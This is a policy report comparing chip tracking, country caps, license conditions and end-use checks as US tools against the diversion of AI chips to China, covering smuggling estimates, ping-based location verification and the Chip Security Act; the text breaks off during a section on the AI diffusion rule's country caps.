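# Chip tracking compared with country caps, license conditions and end-use checks as tools against AI chip diversion

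## How AI chips are diverted and what a tool against diversion can do

Advanced AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, to keep a technological lead and to limit military uses of AI. Large numbers have reached China anyway through diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, owner or user that its export authorization does not allow. Most commonly, a company in a third country buys chips, supposedly for its own use, and ships them on to China.

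The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It can set a country cap, which limits the total computing performance that exporters may send to one country. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS formally repealed in November 2026, contained such caps. BIS can also attach license conditions, such as reporting or security measures, that an exporter or buyer must meet. It can vet a buyer in advance as a validated end user (VEU), who then needs no license for each shipment. US officials can visit a foreign buyer for an end-use check, either before a license is issued, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to confirm that the goods are still there and being used as declared. Trade-data analytics means searching customs, shipping and company-ownership records for patterns that suggest diversion. Location verification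 is any method of confirming where a chip is after export, and "chip tracking" here means the remote, technical kind.

### Which chips the controls cover

The US control list has an entry for the chips themselves, 3A090, and another for the computers and servers that contain them, 4A090. Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the product is the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a chip doesn't get a higher TPP merely by working with shorter numbers. The rules of October 2023 set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the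 H100's.

A second limit applies to sales to China itself. Since January 2026 BIS has considered some license applications case by case instead of presuming a denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the conditions as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, but the newer B200 does not, since it has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100 according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count all the AI chips available to China.

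TPP is an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth. US policy on the H20 has wavered accordingly. The administration banned H20 sales in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and announced in December that it would also permit sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

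Whether a sale needs a license depends on the destination and the buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the license requirements since November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to sell to three groups of countries, one of which is the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS added because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, exporters do not need a license to sell to qualifying buyers headquartered in the US if they report the sale.

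### From designer to user

A typical AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, designs it. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes it. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell then builds it into a server, typically with seven other AI chips. The server may go straight to an AI laboratory or a cloud company, or it may pass through a distributor and one or more resellers first.

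In an interview by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that two features of this supply chain help smugglers. The chips are made outside the United States, so American law enforcement has few chances to notice or stop a diverted shipment. Each sale between the server maker and the user also gives smugglers another chance to divert the chips.

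US authorities know a fair amount about the first sale of AI chips. License applications name the buyer, and large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. Authorities know less once the chips are resold abroad. US export law still applies, but BIS relies largely on sellers to screen their customers and report suspicious activity. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that the law gives sellers little reason to check carefully. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that does only minimal checks is therefore fairly safe from penalties. Grunewald and Fist proposed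 a new duty to notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change location or owner within three months. Without such a duty, a chip can pass from a distributor to a reseller to a shell company without BIS having any record of it.

Once the chip is in China, US authorities can find out very little about it. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

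### How many chips reach China

With so little information, estimates of the total number of diverted chips have to come from models. The best-known estimate for 2024, by Grunewald and Fist, has a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. Grunewald and Fist calculated this volume by multiplying the number of vendors (38 to 150) by each vendor's sales (17 to 1,000 chips a month). They centered the vendor range on the roughly 70 sellers that the *Wall Street Journal* found in July 2024, and their own searches of Chinese online marketplaces found a similar number. In the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy directly from server makers or chip companies and send some of the chips on. They assumed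 one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them.

A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from these ranges many times. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance to the small-lot route alone, 20 percent to both routes together, and 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong. The small lots account for most of the result. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and about 1,560 chips a year per vendor, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year.

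A larger figure now circulates for 2024 and 2025 together. Tavenner gives it as "over 450,000" chips, without naming its source. Two estimates come close. ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into a number of H100s according to its speed on 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that collects data on AI, has a median of 466,000 actual chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents. Since Tavenner writes of chips, Epoch AI's count is the likelier origin. Epoch AI also converted the other two estimates so that all three can stand side by side:

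| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts from known cases of diversion, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales up for undiscovered cases, giving about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal and vendors can advertise. It multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and gives about 700,000. The two estimates should agree because every smuggled chip has to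 leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, and their ranges overlap substantially.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and added its own simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's vendor range for 2024. All three also depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. That one case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

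Detected cases set only a minimum for the number of diverted chips. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and points out that the total depends heavily on how much is hidden. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, the total is 200,000 if half of all diversion stays hidden and a million if 90 percent does. No one has measured what share of chip diversion is detected. Epoch AI assumes that it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, and says that detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the choice.

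The cases in Epoch AI's database add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this sum "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. In the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, only some of the chips reportedly reached China. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that reached China according to the plea deal, which would be worth about $45 million at the roughly $25,000 per chip that other entries in the database imply.

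All this limits what anyone can claim about how well a tool against diversion works. An agency can count the diverted chips that a tool finds, but it cannot say what share of all smuggled chips they make up.

### What a tool can do, and how to compare tools

Some tools against diversion reduce the number of chips that a smuggler could get. A country cap does this without anyone having to know which buyers are honest, so it also restricts honest ones. Other tools screen out bad buyers before the sale, as the vetting of a validated end user does. Still others detect violations afterwards. Detection seldom brings the chips back, but it lets BIS block the buyer's next order. It can also expose earlier shipments, since a smuggler whom investigators catch once has usually left a trail of them. Feldgoise thinks it impossible to prevent smuggling completely and describes the aim of enforcement as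 finding and breaking up the large rings.

Tools also differ in what they can verify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts verification methods by whether they establish a chip's location, the legitimacy of the company that acquires or accesses it, or the use of its computing power. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. A server can be in the building named in the license but belong to the wrong company, and a legitimate owner can rent out a server for a prohibited purpose.

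This report compares the tools on three measures. One is the burden a tool imposes, which includes government spending, work for sellers and buyers, and legitimate sales that are delayed or prevented. Government money is short. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and that covered all controlled goods, not only chips.

A tool's coverage is the share of exported chips, and of diversion routes, that it can observe or restrict. Coverage is separate from how well the tool works where it applies. For example, an inspector who counts serial numbers in a data center is hard to fool, but may visit only a few of the data centers that hold controlled chips.

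Evasion resistance is how much effort, money and risk it takes for a smuggler to defeat the tool. Smugglers have large sums to spend on this. Grunewald and Fist estimate that just three reported cases likely made about $140 million in profit, and they note that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Prices in China give a rough idea of how much resistance smugglers currently meet. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States and were delivered in weeks. Epoch AI allows for resale prices of up to one and a half times or twice the manufacturer's price. In one case, about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million sold for $103 million. The two accounts don't fit together very well, but neither suggests that smugglers have had to spend close to the value of the chips to get past the controls.

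### Three test cases

The differences between the tools are clearest when all of them are applied to the same cases. The cases below are simplified, but each is based on reported smuggling or the current rules. The buyer in each is a company in Malaysia. The cases leave out small-scale trade, such as that of a student in Epoch AI's database who dealt in six chips, because no one proposes to build an enforcement system around it, although it may add up.

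In **case A, the sealed servers**, a front company with a website, an address and plausible papers orders servers from a distributor, then ships them onward without ever switching them on. Chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel such shipments as tea or toys, and people in the trade describe a route through Hong Kong and across the border to Shenzhen. Prosecutors allege a scheme of this general kind in the Super Micro case. Both the location and the holder are wrong, but the servers run no software and send no signals until they reach their real user.

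**Case B: the real data center.** A working cloud company installs its chips, passes a check, and later moves some of them to China. A cruder version has already happened, according to a report in *The Information* that Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a data center, where the chips stayed for some weeks to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect, before going to China. The company in case B is harder to catch because it has real customers, uses electricity, and may still have most of its racks full when someone visits. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is suspected of this kind of diversion. Bloomberg reported that its data centers seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

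Grunewald and Fist guess that such a company would need to keep up to half of its chips to avoid suspicion, depending on how closely anyone watches it, and could divert the rest. If it kept fewer, its low power consumption or its lack of maintenance requests or customers might expose the diversion.

In **Case C, the hidden owner**, the chips go to the approved address and stay there, but the company that owns them is secretly controlled from China. This counts as diversion because the license requirement depends on who owns the chips as well as where they are. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license for any buyer that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located. To get around this requirement, which dates from November 2023, the owner has to hide its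 parent company behind nominees or intermediate firms. The chips' location and operation don't reveal the hidden parent, since both are as expected.

Case C is different from a Malaysian company that openly rents computing time to Chinese customers. US rules generally permitted such rentals until November 2026, when BIS introduced a license requirement for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. Much of that capacity was lawful when the chips were installed, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it involves a concealed owner.

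## Location verification: how a chip's whereabouts are checked after sale

US authorities know little about where AI chips go after the first sale, and location verification could fill part of this gap. In the ping-based method, which gets the most attention, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical introduction, compares this method with older ones such as GPS and considers it the most promising, mainly because it is hard to fake.

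### How a ping limits distance

The check needs a server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, and a secret key in the chip's hardware. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its key to compute a signature for that number and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves which chip replied.
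4. The server calculates how far away the chip can be at most.

The challenge is random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and the key stays inside the chip so that no other computer can reply in its place. A smuggler could set up a computer near the server and have it forward the challenge to a chip in China, but the signal would have to travel to China and back, and the server would detect the delay.

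The calculation in the last step is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. In glass fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

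A cautious verifier would not assume that the signal went through ordinary fiber all the way, since radio links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. At that speed the maximum distance is 750 kilometers, which still rules out Shenzhen easily. With slower replies the choice of speed begins to matter:

| Reply time to Singapore | Maximum distance at fiber speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
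|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds, however good its connection is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is close to the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can delay it, and a chip in nearby Malaysia may take 30 milliseconds if the network is congested or the cable route is indirect. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the chip's maximum possible distance at fiber speed.

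The verifier can reduce this problem by placing servers close to the chips. Many of Malaysia's data centers are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, so fast replies are easy to get. Verification is much harder near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in under 1.5 milliseconds. IAPS expects methods of this type to be precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and the network, and notes that choosing server locations is not trivial.

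According to IAPS, finding out where in the world a chip is without any prior information is difficult, and several problems with it remain unsolved. Confirming that a chip is not in a prohibited country is easier, because the owner states where the chip is and the server only has to test that statement. IAPS thinks software could do this without changes to the hardware, and that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

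Verifiers could estimate distance more precisely by using the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light. IAPS warns that this opens a loophole, since a private fiber line without congestion is faster than usual traffic and makes a chip look closer than it is. The cautious calculation above, which uses the speed of light, avoids the loophole but is less precise. The loss of precision is acceptable for the Malaysian buyer in the three test cases because China is so far away.

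### Why GPS and IP addresses are weaker evidence

GPS is far more precise, usually accurate to within 3 to 100 meters. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust whoever controls the receiver. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200. Satellite signals may also fail to reach a chip inside a data center.

An IP address indicates the network through which a computer connects to the internet. Owners can route their traffic through another country, as ordinary VPN users do, so that the computer appears to be there. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or wifi routers has similar weaknesses, and the chip would typically need at least an antenna. IAPS considers such methods good enough for a company that is under close government supervision and fears being caught, but a smuggler who stands to earn millions is not in that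 position.

The ping method depends on each chip's key staying secret. Anyone who copied a chip's key could answer from Malaysia for a chip in China. IAPS therefore says that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the system, but it thinks that combining the pings with a central register of chips would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries. States remain a concern because the Chinese government might well help its own companies, although the known smuggling cases mostly involve traders and shell companies.

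### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler can keep a chip from responding much more easily than fake its location. A chip can respond only when it has power, runs the right software and can reach the server. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond, nor can chips that the owner has switched off, taken out for repair or cut off from the internet, as some owners do to protect confidential work.

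IAPS proposes that regulators treat chips as suspicious if they never report or stop reporting. To do this, regulators need a list of the chips that exporters have sold, with serial numbers and intended locations. Without the list, nobody would notice that a chip is missing from the replies. Regulators also need a deadline for the first reply after delivery and a limit on how long a chip may later go without replying.

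These limits trade speed against false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and 2 percent are out of service at any time. A system that reports every silent chip at once would produce 200 false alarms. If BIS ignores anything below 2 percent, the company can divert up to 200 chips and call them broken. No one has published figures on how often exported AI chips go offline for ordinary reasons, so there is little basis yet for choosing the limits.

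An owner with an isolated data center would need another way to account for its chips, most likely a physical inspection. For other owners, the system in effect shifts the burden of proof from BIS to them. Today BIS has to find evidence that a chip has moved, but with regular pings an honest owner can easily prove that it has not. BIS can then concentrate on owners who fail to do so.

### What already exists

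The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to working prototypes of the technology on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centers to protect them against theft and other security breaches. Alphabet has an easier task than BIS would, because it owns both the chips and the buildings, and the people who run the data centers want the system to work.

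Nvidia's own software is more relevant because Nvidia's customers run it on chips that they own. Before its release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional update that customers could install mainly to monitor their chips' performance. The software also used time delays as evidence of which country a chip was operating in. It relied on the chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data and software during processing. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, according to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

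Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. It confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. The company's position had changed by December 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Two days after that report, chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

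So far this is a company's requirement for some of its customers. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) does not give the number of chips covered or an error rate, and it reports no test against an owner who tries to deceive the software. Huang concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia also announced the requirement while under pressure from Congress over its sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diversion, so it is too early to judge how strictly Nvidia will apply it.

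Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also used a much older technique, secretly putting tracking devices into selected shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted to China. These trackers, often hidden in the packaging, work independently of the chips, so they can follow a server that nobody has switched on. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and smugglers who know about the practice can search the boxes. Hidden trackers can help gather evidence on particular suspects, but they would be a poor way to track hundreds of thousands of chips.

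### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), supporters of the Act present it as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which recommended location verification.

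The Act is often called a chip-tracking bill, but it would not necessarily lead to any tracking. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", and the Secretary of Commerce would choose which kinds are acceptable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text and counts about four options, among them pings and periodic inspections. A fuller list is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the House's annual defense bill:

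- inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, or another company that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a prohibited country.

The June version also lets the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by company. An American cloud company in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while an unknown buyer in Malaysia might have to accept pings. This would save effort where the risk is low, but the Act's effect on smuggling would depend largely on the Commerce Department's decisions.

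The March text would give the Secretary one year after enactment to require the mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. Within the same year, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This duty is essential for the ping method because a chip's failure to respond is the most likely sign of smuggling. The June version made the duty optional by providing that the rule "may include" it. If the Secretary left it out, companies could have a working ping system without having to report the chips that fail to respond.

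Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The Secretary would have two years to assess possible improvements and then up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, but stronger ones might not be due until the end of 2030. Rehman, a layperson without legal training, considers both periods far too long and urges the Commerce Department to move faster than the law requires.

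Under the June version, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a feature that hinders the chip's operation, such as a geographic lock or a kill switch, which lets someone disable the chip remotely. This wording is weaker than a ban, though supporters can describe it as one. The Act would not order the Secretary to require such features, but another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged. A clause like the one on kill switches covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so any ping system under the Act would likely be software-based.

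The Act would also have limited effect on chips already abroad, because it would apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with its owner would apparently not need a mechanism, and an owner who secretly sends it to China is unlikely to install one first. Nor would the Act reach the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved. Both versions would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

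The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million for 2026 to 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten additional BIS employees who would finalize the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The same document finds that the cost of the bill's mandates to private companies would stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for private-sector mandates. That finding covers only requests for information to companies that need no license, because the Congressional Budget Office did not count new conditions for an export license as mandates. The document does not estimate what the mechanisms would cost Nvidia or its customers.

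The Chip Security Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Rehman expected the final text in December. On November 30 House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was still calling for the defense bill to include restrictions that keep advanced American technology from China. Congress nearly always passes the NDAA, so the Chip Security Act would have a much better chance of becoming law as part of it than in a separate vote.

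### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for years of further review and for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, in which the industry opposes a requirement to deploy the technology because nobody has deployed it widely.

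Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had discussed the technical safeguards with him and their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster is a sponsor of the Act, and his recollection of a private conversation would be weak evidence on its own.

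In May 2025, independent technical experts told Reuters that much of the technology needed for location verification was already in Nvidia's chips. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require location checks from a class of foreign customers. If Nvidia can require these checks, it is hard to see how they would be infeasible when the law requires them.

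The objection that location verification is "untested" is harder to dismiss. A prototype shows that a chip can answer a ping and that the server can calculate a distance. Google's system shows that a company can do this across many data centers. Neither shows what happens when the chip's owner could gain a few million dollars by defeating the system. The industry's demand for validation would be more convincing if companies specifically asked for outside experts to spend some months attacking a real system. The June version of the Act would require a similar assessment on paper of how easily someone could tamper with each mechanism and what that would cost at scale, but not until two years after enactment.

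The security objection is that any new function in a chip may give attackers a new way in, though the risk depends largely on the function. To answer a ping, a chip only has to sign a number and send it back, without accepting commands or revealing what it is computing. IAPS stresses that the method would let owners prove where their chips are and would not allow invasive monitoring against their will. The Action Fund adds that chips already send out data on temperature and power consumption, so location would be a small addition. These replies are reasonable for a simple ping but would not cover a kill switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a data center.

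Foreign buyers have some reason to wonder whether location verification would lead to controls that disable or slow chips. Foster's plan, as Reuters described it in May 2025, also included a rule to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS mentions remote locking and throttling as possible later steps. The June version's clause on kill switches only partly addresses this concern, for the reason given above.

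The most visible evidence that tracking could harm trust abroad comes from China. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. According to Fortune (2025), they cited the proposals in Congress and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The US administration was in fact interested in tracking at the time. In August, a senior official said there was discussion of possible software or physical changes to the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

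This episode shows that tracking gives Beijing an argument against American chips. It is weaker evidence of how buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would react, since they have to weigh tracking against the risk of not getting the chips at all. In case buyers do turn elsewhere, the June version would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export controls had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. Neither the industry nor the Act's supporters have yet produced data on how many sales chipmakers would lose under the requirement, though Nvidia's own rule for neoclouds may soon provide some.

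### The three test cases

In case A, the sealed servers would not reply to a ping system, which for the first weeks would look exactly like an honest delivery awaiting installation. If the rules allow 60 days for the first reply, then by the time BIS learns that the first shipment has missed the deadline, the chips will have been in Shenzhen for weeks, and a front company receiving monthly shipments will have just taken delivery of its third. The company can then close, and the people behind it can register another.

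If chips had to respond by a deadline, a missed deadline would still be useful. BIS would have the serial numbers, the distributor and a date, and could stop that distributor's next sale to a similar buyer. This depends on the list of chips sold and on a duty to report chips that don't respond. The user in China has a strong reason to keep the chips from contacting the landmark server, so BIS would probably learn that the chips are missing but not where they are.

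A lock that keeps a chip from working until it passes its first location check would do much better in case A, because the smuggled chips would be worth little on arrival. Foster suggested essentially this in 2025. Such a lock also raises the strongest objections over security and trust, and the June version of the Act does not direct the Secretary to require it. Hidden trackers are the other method that can work on sealed servers, if investigators happen to pick the right shipment.

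Nvidia's new requirement is unlikely to help much in case A. It applies to cloud companies, and the front company has no cloud.

The method works far better in Case B. The data center installs its chips, and each one replies from Malaysia, which establishes its normal delay. When the company later sends some of them to China, those chips stop replying, or reply much more slowly if someone reconnects them. Full racks and a plausible electricity bill would not hide this, because the server checks each chip separately, and the remaining chips cannot reply in place of the missing ones without the missing chips' keys. In the reported case of the 2,400 H100s that spent some weeks in a rented Malaysian data center, all of the chips would have stopped replying within days.

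Regular pings would also give BIS a better basis for investigating missing chips at a company like Megaspeed. Huang told the Senate he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting any. Nvidia or BIS could compare the number of chips sold to the company with the number that replied last month. Megaspeed might have an innocent explanation for a difference, but it would have to give one, and an inspector could ask to see the chips that had not replied.

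A patient company could still divert a few chips each month, report them as defective and stay below the threshold for false alarms. In the example of 10,000 chips, it could have only about 200 missing at a time unless it could show that it had properly scrapped the earlier ones. Grunewald and Fist thought that such a company could divert half its stock or more, so even a fairly tolerant ping system would sharply reduce diversion. This makes case B the strongest argument for location verification, provided the chips have the software before they leave the seller and somebody follows up on the alarms.

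In case C, every ping succeeds because the chips are where they should be. More frequent pings or a more precise method would make no difference. A perfect record could even make the buyer look safer than it is, if BIS or Nvidia treats a confirmed location as a sign of good character. Under the Act, the commerce secretary could record each chip's current user, but sellers and owners would have to supply that information, since the signature identifies only the chip.

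Openly rented computing power raises the same difficulty, even though no owner is hidden. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A ping would correctly place the chips in those countries but would not show who was using them.

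## Country caps and country-based license requirements

A country cap limits how many chips may legally enter a country, regardless of who buys them or what happens to them afterwards. Unlike a ping system, it does not depend on the chips replying or on somebody following up when they stop. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 contained such caps for most countries, but BIS never enforced them. Since November 2026, Malaysia and four other countries have faced a simpler control, a license requirement without a cap.

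### How the caps worked

BIS issued the diffusion rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. It sorted countries into three groups, and a country's group determined how BIS would treat an application.

The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, made up the most favored group. A company with its headquarters and data center in these countries could buy chips without a license or a cap once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass them on. The seller had to report that certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, BIS would review license applications with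 a presumption of denial. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 embargoed countries. The remaining countries, about 150, formed the middle group, which included Malaysia, Singapore, India, Brazil and Poland.

Each country in the middle group had a total cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, and deny them afterwards. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Chips already in a country when the count began in January 2025 did not use up any of its cap.

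A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent if it gave the United States certain assurances. BIS had listed no such countries when it published the rule. Sales to validated end users did not count against the cap because, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these buyers had their own allocations.

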